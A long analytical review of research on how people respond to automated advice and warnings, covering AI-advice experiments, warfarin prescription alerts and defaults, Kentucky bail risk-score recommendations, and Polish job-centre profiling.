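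Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who answered first got 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so that gap on its own may be due to chance and is only weak evidence that answering first did harm.

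Among participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, first answers remained about as accurate as before. They heard the recordings well enough, but gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they tended to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. Only three people in each group reported, without being prompted, that the AI had become less reliable. An independent answer helps only if people are willing to keep it, and the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% probably made them less willing.

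More thinking may also fail to correct errors caused by gaps in knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know what a particular murmur sounds like won't recognise it by listening for longer. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training or tools aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits.

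Even when people catch more of a machine's mistakes, the final result can be worse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared having an AI or a human give the first opinion on a mammogram before a second reader reviewed it. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% versus 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI flagged too many healthy women.

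### Cadets who kept their first answer

Some people seem better than others at keeping a correct first answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

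In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. But the cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, where guessing would score about 50%, and the adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people knew more about AI.

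Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Those figures are probably far too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In such a trial, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is nearly all of the about 524 easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

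Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the machine's advice, so it can't show whether that order protected anyone from following wrong advice. But one group was about twice as likely as the other to follow wrong advice, even though both saw the same sequence of screens, so the effect of making people answer first could depend heavily on who they are.

### Questions about a plan

Answering first is harder when the machine's output is a long document, because people don't want to write a report before seeing the AI's draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a different form of cognitive forcing, in which people read the AI's work but had to answer questions about it before they could accept it. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error,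 such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed". The group that only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the group that only considered what might go wrong accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This is better evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question helps.

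In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. Compared with the raw results, however, this analysis puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order and makes faulty plans look easier to judge than sound ones, rather than harder. The analysis may have counted wrong judgements as right and right ones as wrong, in which case looking for assumptions did help. Until someone checks this, the experiment only weakly supports either conclusion.

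Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what improved their judgements. They rated answering both sets of questions as more helpful than answering either set alone, but answering both didn't produce better judgements than answering only the question about assumptions.

### Friction only where the person knows more

If forcing always makes people miss some good advice, designers could save it for decisions where the person is likely to be right and the machine wrong. Buçinca and colleagues proposed something like this in 2021, and Collins, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024). They had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, with a button they could press to see a language model's answer. In one group, people who had beaten the model on a topic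 in a short quiz had to confirm that they really wanted to see its answer, in a box that also showed their own estimated score and the model's.

Unlike an ordinary "are you sure?" box, this one appeared before the answer and gave people a reason to rely on themselves. People who saw it looked at the model's answers less often than those who didn't, but their accuracy was almost the same. In mathematics, where the model was right only about 30% of the time, they scored 66%, compared with 67% in the group without the box.

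They also asked for less help in biology, although nobody had seen the box on that topic. The warnings about mathematics and foreign policy may have made them think less of the model in general, or more of themselves. On average they guessed that the model would get 55% of biology questions right, while the other group guessed 60%. Both groups scored 67% in biology. The model's accuracy was about 90%, so anyone who had always followed it would have done much better.

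## Prescription software: warnings that take a click and warnings that take a phone call

A doctor who orders drugs on a hospital computer always chooses the drug and dose before the software checks the order against the patient's record. The software displays a warning if, for example, the patient already takes something that makes the new drug dangerous. By then she has a plan, and the warning has to change her mind. This reverses the roles found with coding agents and payment assistants, where the software proposes an action and a person checks it, but a designer still has to decide what happens to the order if the doctor ignores the warning.

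A passive alert, unlike a soft or hard stop, lets the order go through even if the prescriber doesn't respond. A research group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a soft stop and something close to a hard stop in two randomised trials published in 2010. Both trials concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding when taken with certain other medicines.

### Two trials with warfarin

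In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (painkillers such as ibuprofen). They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings. The control group saw the passive message that came with the hospital's commercial software. The other group saw a customised alert that required a response, which the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs NSAID customized alert*, describes as a "reason for override".

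The researchers counted an alert as successful when the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered it. This happened after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%), so having to answer made no detectable difference. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Given the passive alert's 28% success rate, that interval corresponds to a success rate of roughly 15% to 35% for the customised alert, so a modest improvement is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

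The second trial began a week after the first, in August 2006. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a much stronger warning about combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They randomised 1,981 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, at two Philadelphia hospitals. When someone in the hard-stop group tried to order both drugs, the software blocked the order and displayed a message prohibiting the combination unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The prescriber could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, an exception that clinicians used only seven times.

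The control group followed the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who had ordered the two drugs together. Prescribers in both groups might have the same conversation with a pharmacist, but the defaults differed. In the control group, an order stood unless the pharmacist's call led to a change, while in the hard-stop group it did not go through unless the prescriber called.

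| | Warfarin and painkillers | Warfarin and the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians randomised | 1,963 | 1,981 |
| New warning | Prescriber gives a reason | Prescriber phones the pharmacy or enters the one exception |
| Control group | Passive message | Pharmacist phones the prescriber |
| Drug not reordered, new warning | 25% of 464 alerts | 57.2% of 194 alerts |
| Drug not reordered, control group | 28% of 560 alerts | 13.5% of 148 alerts |
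| Dates | August 2006 – December 2007 | August 2006 – February 2007 |

The hard stop had a strong effect, but the two trials don't isolate the effect of a phone call. They involved different drugs and different control groups, and nobody tried a soft stop on the antibiotic combination. Prescribers may also have taken the antibiotic warning more seriously. Strom described that interaction as one of very few that research has shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health organisation. But the control group kept ordering the combination, so the interaction's importance evidently wasn't enough by itself to stop prescribers.

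The hospitals' ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the control group the new alert, because the alert seemed certain to work. It agreed to the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. Six months later, about three and a half weeks before the planned end, it stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received drugs on time. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a patient who got the antibiotic three days late and a critically ill patient who did not get it when it was needed to prevent infection. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The hospitals went back to having pharmacists make the phone calls.

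### Why "did not reorder" is not "better off"

The 57.2% figure measures what prescribers did at the keyboard within ten minutes of an alert. A doctor who dropped the order because she recognised the danger counted as a success, and so did one who meant to phone the pharmacy after her ward round but forgot. A control-group doctor who cancelled the order when a pharmacist rang half an hour later would presumably have counted as a failure, which makes the hard stop look better by comparison.

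The trial may also have counted some good responses as bad. The message told anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first. A prescriber who did that and then ordered warfarin again would have been counted as reordering the drug that set off the alert, even though the patient was no longer getting both. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a report on the trial, 78 of the 83 reorders in the hard-stop group were for warfarin. Some of those prescribers may have been following the message's instructions.

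Giving up an order helps the patient only if the order was a mistake. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, and some of them, including people with HIV, had good reason to. If the warning blocks an order for one of these patients, the patient misses a treatment. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the four delays, but four cases are too few to be reassuring. Even if half of all such delays did harm, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance of seeing no harm in four cases.

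The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many patients were spared the drug combination for each one whose treatment was delayed. Had the hard-stop group behaved like the control group, it would have dropped about 26 orders after its 194 alerts. It dropped 111, or 85 more. The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, so those 85 orders represent perhaps 23 people. Four patients had their treatment delayed, so about six were spared the combination for every one who waited for a drug.

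Whether sparing six patients the drug combination is worth one delayed treatment depends on how dangerous the combination and the delays are. If, for illustration, the combination caused an extra serious bleed in two patients out of 100, sparing six patients would prevent 0.12 bleeds on average. The hard stop would then do more good than harm only if fewer than 12% of delays led to something equally serious. The trial measured neither rate. Its monthly checks covered treatment delays, not bleeding. Strom and Schinnar accept that they can't tell whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and another three and a half weeks of the trial would not have changed that.

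### When a warning is worth a phone call

A stop has to be judged by how often its warning is right, how often it appears and how long it takes to get past. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, an article on Yale researchers' review of hard stops, says that 6–8% of orders in electronic health records now set off an alert. Suppose a doctor enters 100 orders a day and gets seven alerts, and that clicking past an alert takes her five seconds while phoning the pharmacy takes five minutes.

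| | Click | Phone call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time spent per day | 35 seconds | 35 minutes |
| Time per correct warning, if 1 alert in 20 is right | 100 seconds | 100 minutes |
| Time per correct warning, if 1 alert in 2 is right | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |

No hospital could require a phone call for all seven alerts, and patients would have to wait during the calls. Requiring a click for each is practical, but clicking takes so little effort that the prescriber can dismiss all seven without reading them, and if 19 in 20 are wrong she will rarely regret it. Having to type a reason isn't much of an obstacle either, because any reason is accepted. Hard stops, such as a required phone call, therefore make most sense for warnings that are rare and usually right.

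Only 55 of the 985 clinicians in the hard-stop group triggered the warfarin warning during the six months, on average three or four times each. It worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective after that, although a gap between the groups remained at the end. People approving a coding agent's commands also pay less attention with repetition, but they had seen dozens of prompts. Fatigue from this warning seems an incomplete explanation for the decline, because clinicians saw it so few times. Prescribers may also have learned, or told one another, how to get the order through.

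Clinicians usually override ordinary alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. When clinicians had to give a reason, they often entered something like "Will monitor", which shows little about whether they had considered the risk.

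As with programmers' approval rates, a high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The share of overrides that were inappropriate is more useful, and it ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. Some of that range must come from differences in the alerts and in how researchers judged them, but false alarms can also cause real mistakes. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who habitually override alerts come to overlook the correct ones too. Removing bad warnings may therefore do more for patients than making every warning harder to dismiss.

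Soft stops had a more favourable result at a large eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. When doctors received a reminder they could ignore, they abandoned or corrected only 0.99% of the prescriptions. When a warning required them to revise the prescription or give a reason, they abandoned or corrected 54.2%. When revision was mandatory, they abandoned or corrected 96.91%.

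The hospital used the three levels for different problems, so these percentages alone don't show that more friction stops more errors. Doctors changed or dropped 67.8% of prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but just 1.7% of those where the drug didn't seem to suit the diagnosis. They can correct a dose quickly while keeping the treatment plan, but if they accept that the drug is wrong, they have to start again.

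One nasal spray accounted for a large share of the prescriptions that warnings stopped. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists changed its dosing rule for children aged 3 to 11, and the number of flagged prescriptions for it rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors changed or dropped 15,113 of the flagged spray prescriptions, about 85%. Reminders and mandatory blocks together stopped fewer than 4,000 prescriptions of any kind, so at least 11,000 of the spray corrections must have come from warnings, about three in ten of all the prescriptions that warnings stopped. The soft stop probably owed much of its success to flagging a specific problem that was easy to fix. The warfarin alert lacked this advantage, because a doctor treating someone's pain can't solve the problem by changing a number.

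The Shanghai system also has an automatic default. If a pharmacist was online when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, the software sent the prescription to the pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to object before it counted as approved. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of the 1,384 cases they received, and 221 of those prescriptions went ahead. A doctor could also override a pharmacist's objection by giving a reason, and when doctors did so, 58 of 60 prescriptions went through. This review was a much weaker check than the Philadelphia phone call because an order could proceed without the pharmacist's agreement.

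### What happened to patients

Most research on prescription warnings measures only their effect on prescribing. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues measured clinical outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for controlled studies comparing interaction checking with similar care without it. They found eight studies, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

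The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the intended change in prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). The harmful interactions they were meant to prevent became slightly less common, but not statistically significantly (odds ratio 0.86, confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or no benefit.

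*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports more favourable results. Prescribing improved in 58 of them, and seven of the 11 that reported patient outcomes found a benefit. But the review counts favourable studies without estimating the size of the effects, and most of its studies compare periods before and after an alert was introduced. Prescribing improved in 50 of these 56 before-and-after studies, compared with eight of 13 randomised trials. For interaction alerts, the kind used in Philadelphia, only five of ten studies found any improvement in prescribing.

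The two reviews can present the same benefit very differently. The seven favourable studies include a Dutch trial by Bakker and colleagues (2024), who tailored interaction alerts to intensive care and found that patients spent less time there. Holbrook and colleagues, probably referring to the same trial, report a reduction of three hours and call it possibly irrelevant.

Hard stops have a better record than soft stops of changing what doctors do, and some studies have linked them to better health. The Yale researchers reviewed 32 articles, most of which reported improvements, including fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs. Three of the four studies that compared hard and soft stops favoured the hard stop. None of the four compared how often patients were harmed under each, so the case for choosing a hard stop over a soft one still rests mainly on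 changes in doctors' behaviour.

The same review shows how people get around a stop they dislike. At one hospital, clinicians avoided a note template because it made them record the purpose of chemotherapy, and documentation did not improve. In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. A false entry is worse than an override because it hides the disagreement and leaves an error in the record for the next doctor. Users were more accepting of stops where designers had involved them and responded quickly to complaints.

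### Making the generic drug the default

All these warnings arrive after the doctor has made a choice. Designers can also change what happens to an order if the doctor does nothing further. In November 2014, the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a "dispense as written" checkbox to its prescription screen. If the doctor left it empty, the patient got the generic equivalent of a brand-name drug, usually at a lower price. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*, studied the effect on prescribing across all specialties. Penn Medicine reported that the generic share rose immediately from 75% to over 98% for drugs used in ten common conditions.

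The software substitutes the generic unless the doctor opts out, so this is an automatic default. Opting out takes one tick, which is less work than typing a reason and far less than phoning a pharmacist. The effort each design requires is therefore a poor guide to how much it changed prescribing.

| Design | What the doctor does to keep her original choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customised painkiller alert | Gives a reason | Drug not reordered after 25% of alerts, against 28% with a passive message |
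| Antibiotic hard stop | Phones the pharmacy or enters an exception | Drug not reordered after 57.2% of alerts, against 13.5% with existing practice |
| List showing only generics | Clicks another tab | Generic share up by 5.4 percentage points |
| "Dispense as written" box | Ticks the box | Generic share up from 75% to over 98% |

*Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) describes the third design, an earlier attempt at the same hospitals. When a doctor in one of the participating clinics searched for a brand-name drug, the software listed only its generic equivalents and put the brands on a separate tab. Patel and colleagues cite this design's smaller effect, which they report for internal medicine doctors, as evidence that defaults do not all work alike.

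The checkbox was much more effective than the list, although both designs favoured generics and made the brand available with a click. The list changed what the doctor saw while she was looking for a drug, but she could still go and find the familiar name. With the checkbox, she could pick a brand out of habit and the patient would still get the generic unless she took the extra step of insisting on the brand. The clinics and dates also differed, so the designs may not account for all of the gap.

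Brand-name drugs fell from 25% of prescriptions to under 2% once doctors had to tick a box to keep them, a drop of more than 90%. This suggests that most doctors had no strong view, since a doctor who firmly believed that a patient needed the brand would have ticked the box. For most of these drugs the generic does the same job, so accepting it has no downside for the doctor and doesn't change her treatment plan.

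Doctors overrode the default more often when they had a reason to. They ticked the box 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels differ from those of its generic version. The box was just as easy to tick for every other drug, so effort alone can't explain the difference. This shows that the default left room for medical judgement where doctors thought it mattered, though it doesn't prove that 22% was the right share.

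If a doctor cancels an antibiotic because of a warning about warfarin, the patient is left without treatment for an infection or protection against one. A preset works better here if it comes with another treatment. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert at Sanford Health, in the United States, for patients whose genes make certain painkillers riskier. The alert is preset to remove the drug and offers an order for naproxen, a more suitable painkiller, so the doctor can accept the change and still treat the pain.

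The generic study compared prescribing before and after the change without a control group, although an immediate jump of 23 percentage points is hard to attribute to anything else. It also measured prescriptions, not health. The clearest benefit is financial. The effect lasted for two and a half years, and Penn Medicine estimates in *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates* that it saved more than $32 million in that time.

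A wrong substitution here would usually be less serious than three days without an antibiotic, so it is easier to let the software act by itself. But the checkbox was so effective because doctors were indifferent, and that indifference would also make it a poor safeguard against a bad preset. Doctors knew about Synthroid, but if another generic turned out to be unsuitable for a reason they hadn't heard of, hardly any would think to tick the box.

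## Officials who may overrule a score: Kentucky bail and Polish job centres

Most doctors accepted generic drugs as the default because they had no strong view about brands, but judges usually do have a view about whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2011 Kentucky passed House Bill 463 (HB 463), which made release without money bail the presumed outcome for defendants with a low or moderate risk score. Judges who departed from that outcome had to give a reason.

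After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, works out the score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge hears about the alleged offence and the defendant, then decides in a few minutes. If she sets money bail, the defendant stays in jail until someone pays. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

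When HB 463 took effect, the score came from a checklist of 12 questions. A defendant with another case pending got 7 points, for example, and one without a settled local address got 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer told the judge the level but not the number of points.

### A presumption that still needed a judge

According to the 2011 text in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" low-risk defendants released on their own recognisance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond, which they pay only if they break its terms. A later version on FindLaw, a legal reference site, applies the same rule to moderate-risk defendants but requires the court to consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring. Despite this wording, a judge could in practice override the recommendation by saying a few words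 to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk" (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Under HB 463, a defendant stayed in jail if the judge said nothing, so the law didn't create a fully automatic default. It changed which decision needed a reason, so that judges had to give one to overrule the score. This added little effort, because the judge had to speak to the officer whatever she decided.

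Kentucky later came closer to a true automatic default. *Kentucky Supreme Court Expands Availability of Pretrial Release*, a summary by the law firm Adams Attorneys, describes automatic release for many people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Those with low scores, and some with moderate ones, could go home before appearing in court.

### How often judges overruled it

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared what happened after HB 463 with what would have happened if judges had always followed the presumption. Before the law, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got out of jail before trial, including those who paid to get out. Full compliance would have raised that by 37 percentage points, to 100%. The rate actually rose by 4 points, to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

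Release without payment rose more, by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, according to The Intercept (2020), which cites Stevenson's earlier study. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson said that judges were "going back to their prior ways". The gap between 13 points and 4 suggests that many of the people who benefited would otherwise have paid for their release. They gained by keeping that money, but releasing them without payment did little to reduce the number of people in jail.

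The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overruling the presumption about two-thirds of the time. (The match with the 37-point rise that full compliance would have produced is a coincidence.) Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, while others almost never did, so two people with the same score could have very different prospects depending on which judge took the call.

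Something similar happened in Virginia, which in 2002 adopted a score meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders so that judges could keep them out of prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders who received an alternative to incarceration went from 34% to 33%, and the median judge granted one to only about 40% of the people the tool recommended.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

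Albright found that the recommendation had a large effect, although these figures might suggest otherwise. Governments usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky, however, used the same checklist from March 2011 to June 2013 and introduced the recommendations on 8 June 2011. Albright studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions from that period, excluding offences for which police were to issue a citation instead of making an arrest under HB 463.

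High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so they serve as the control group in a simple comparison. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterwards, this share rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the high-risk group. Judges became more lenient at every score from 0 to 13, but their leniency toward high-risk defendants hardly changed.

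The legislature was asking judges to release many more defendants without money bail, not just to sort them more accurately. About 90% of defendants scored below 14, the cut-off for the lenient recommendation, but judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases. A cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice.

Albright then compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off. A score of 13 indicates nearly the same risk as a score of 14, but only defendants with 13 received the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap had other causes, since "moderate" sounds better than "high" and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points,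 an increase of roughly 40% relative to the leniency rate at a score of 14, which was about 16%.

HB 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored it before, part of the 6.2 points could come from their now taking the "moderate" label into account. Albright estimated how many had ignored it by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't.

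| Line between | What differs across the line | Gap in leniency before the law | Gap after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6) | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower line, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the label in about 80% of cases. The 6.2 points could therefore include at most a fifth of the label's effect at the upper line. That effect is at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8), so a fifth of it is at most 1.6 points. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions.

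The true uncertainty is wider than that range because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the calculation treats the 80% as exact although it comes from a small and noisy difference. The direction of the effect is much more certain, partly because the effect also appears in cases where the label could have given a judge hardly any information. For people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, leniency rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

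### Why both results can be true

Near the cut-off, the share of defendants whom judges treated leniently rose by 6 percentage points, from 16% to about 22%. That is a large relative increase, but judges still overruled the recommendation for the other 78%. The same arithmetic applies to low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole.

| Low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before the law | After | With full compliance |
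|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No money bail set (Albright) | 31% | about 46% | 100% |
| Out of jail before trial (Stevenson and Doleac) | 63% | 67% | 100% |

Albright estimates that judges moved 15 of a possible 69 points towards full compliance. The two rows also measure different things. A judge's decision not to require money does not change the release rate if the defendant would have paid. Albright's data end in June 2013, while Stevenson followed judges for longer and saw the effect fade.

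### A recommendation as cover

Judges have a reason to lean towards money bail even when they think a defendant is probably safe to release. If they release someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, whereas nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have come to court. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation would shift some of the blame for a visible mistake from the judge to the legislature.

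In Albright's model, a judge chooses leniency when

p × M < q × D

where p is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested if released without money bail, M is the cost to the judge when that happens, q is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail and D is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that M is 10, q is 60% and D is 2. The judge is then lenient whenever p is below 12%. If the recommendation reduces M to 7, she is lenient whenever p is below about 17%. Her opinion of each defendant hasn't changed, but those with a risk between 12% and 17% now go home. For a judge who sees no cost in jailing people, D is zero, and reducing M makes no difference unless it removes the blame entirely. This might explain why some judges almost never followed the presumption.

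New information is a weak alternative explanation, because judges already knew most of the risk levels and became more lenient even in the most obvious cases. Inertia is also a weak explanation, because judges overruled the recommendation in most cases, even though following it would have saved them the effort of giving a reason. Habit seems mainly to have kept judges from following the new presumption.

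Obedience is harder to rule out as an explanation. The law used the words "shall order", and some judges may have become more lenient because they thought they had to, or because they took the cut-off as the legislature's view of an acceptable risk. Neither reason involves fear of blame. Albright's evidence about blame is anecdotal. In New York, for example, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, after a man released on low bail killed people, some people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

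Elections could provide a sharper test of whether recommendations work by protecting judges from blame. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to give harsher sentences as re-election approaches. If protection from blame is the reason, recommendations should matter most to judges who are about to face voters. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, and two successive governors supported bail reform. The state's jail population fell sharply after it adopted risk assessment. This fits an explanation based on judges' incentives, but New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time.

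It is also unclear why the effect faded in Kentucky. The law still offered judges protection from criticism, but they may have discovered that it didn't protect them much, or that nobody questioned a two-word reason. Some of the later decline may also reflect new scores, because Kentucky replaced the checklist in mid-2013.

### Whether the overrides were any good

A judge who overrules a score may know something important that the checklist leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether overrides improved decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges also saw a risk score and a recommendation.

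The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 70 with the lowest scores. This separates accuracy from leniency, because a judge who releases fewer people but ranks them as the algorithm does gets the same result as the algorithm.

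Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, Angelova and colleagues used the city's more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have held, so their cases show how such defendants behave. The researchers extrapolated from these cases to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had been released.

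On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new crimes, and when they used other methods to fill in the missing outcomes.

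Skilled and unskilled judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants, so a court couldn't identify the skilled ones by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail, while less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

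Making every override harder would therefore probably prevent many bad decisions in that city, but it would also discourage the few judges whose overrides help. It could still be worthwhile, since the average override made decisions worse. A court that tracked each judge's results could do better by letting the skilled ones override scores freely.

The findings don't show that Kentucky's judges were wrong to overrule the presumption. Angelova and colleagues studied a different place and deliberately set aside the question of how many people to release, which was the main thing HB 463 tried to change. A Kentucky judge could rank defendants perfectly by risk and still reject the recommendation because she thought a cut-off of 14 was too generous. A more accurate score wouldn't settle that disagreement, which would be about how much risk the public should accept.

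### Polish counsellors who kept the computer's category

In Poland, staff at job centres could also overrule a score, but they almost never did. From 2014, counsellors used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". According to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, about two-thirds of people went into the second profile, which offered the widest range of help. Around 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and could get very little help.

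The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and the counsellor entered the rest during an interview. It then calculated a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. In 2014 each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average. If each person was profiled once, these figures imply that the counsellors who changed any profiles changed only about three each.

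To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification. A message highlighted in green warned her that the system recorded all changes and that the ministry could check them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite both the time this took and the prospect of scrutiny as reasons for the low rate. Niklas likewise writes that staff lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

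The interviews were short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% took four minutes or less. Counsellors may have skipped some questions when they thought they knew the answer.

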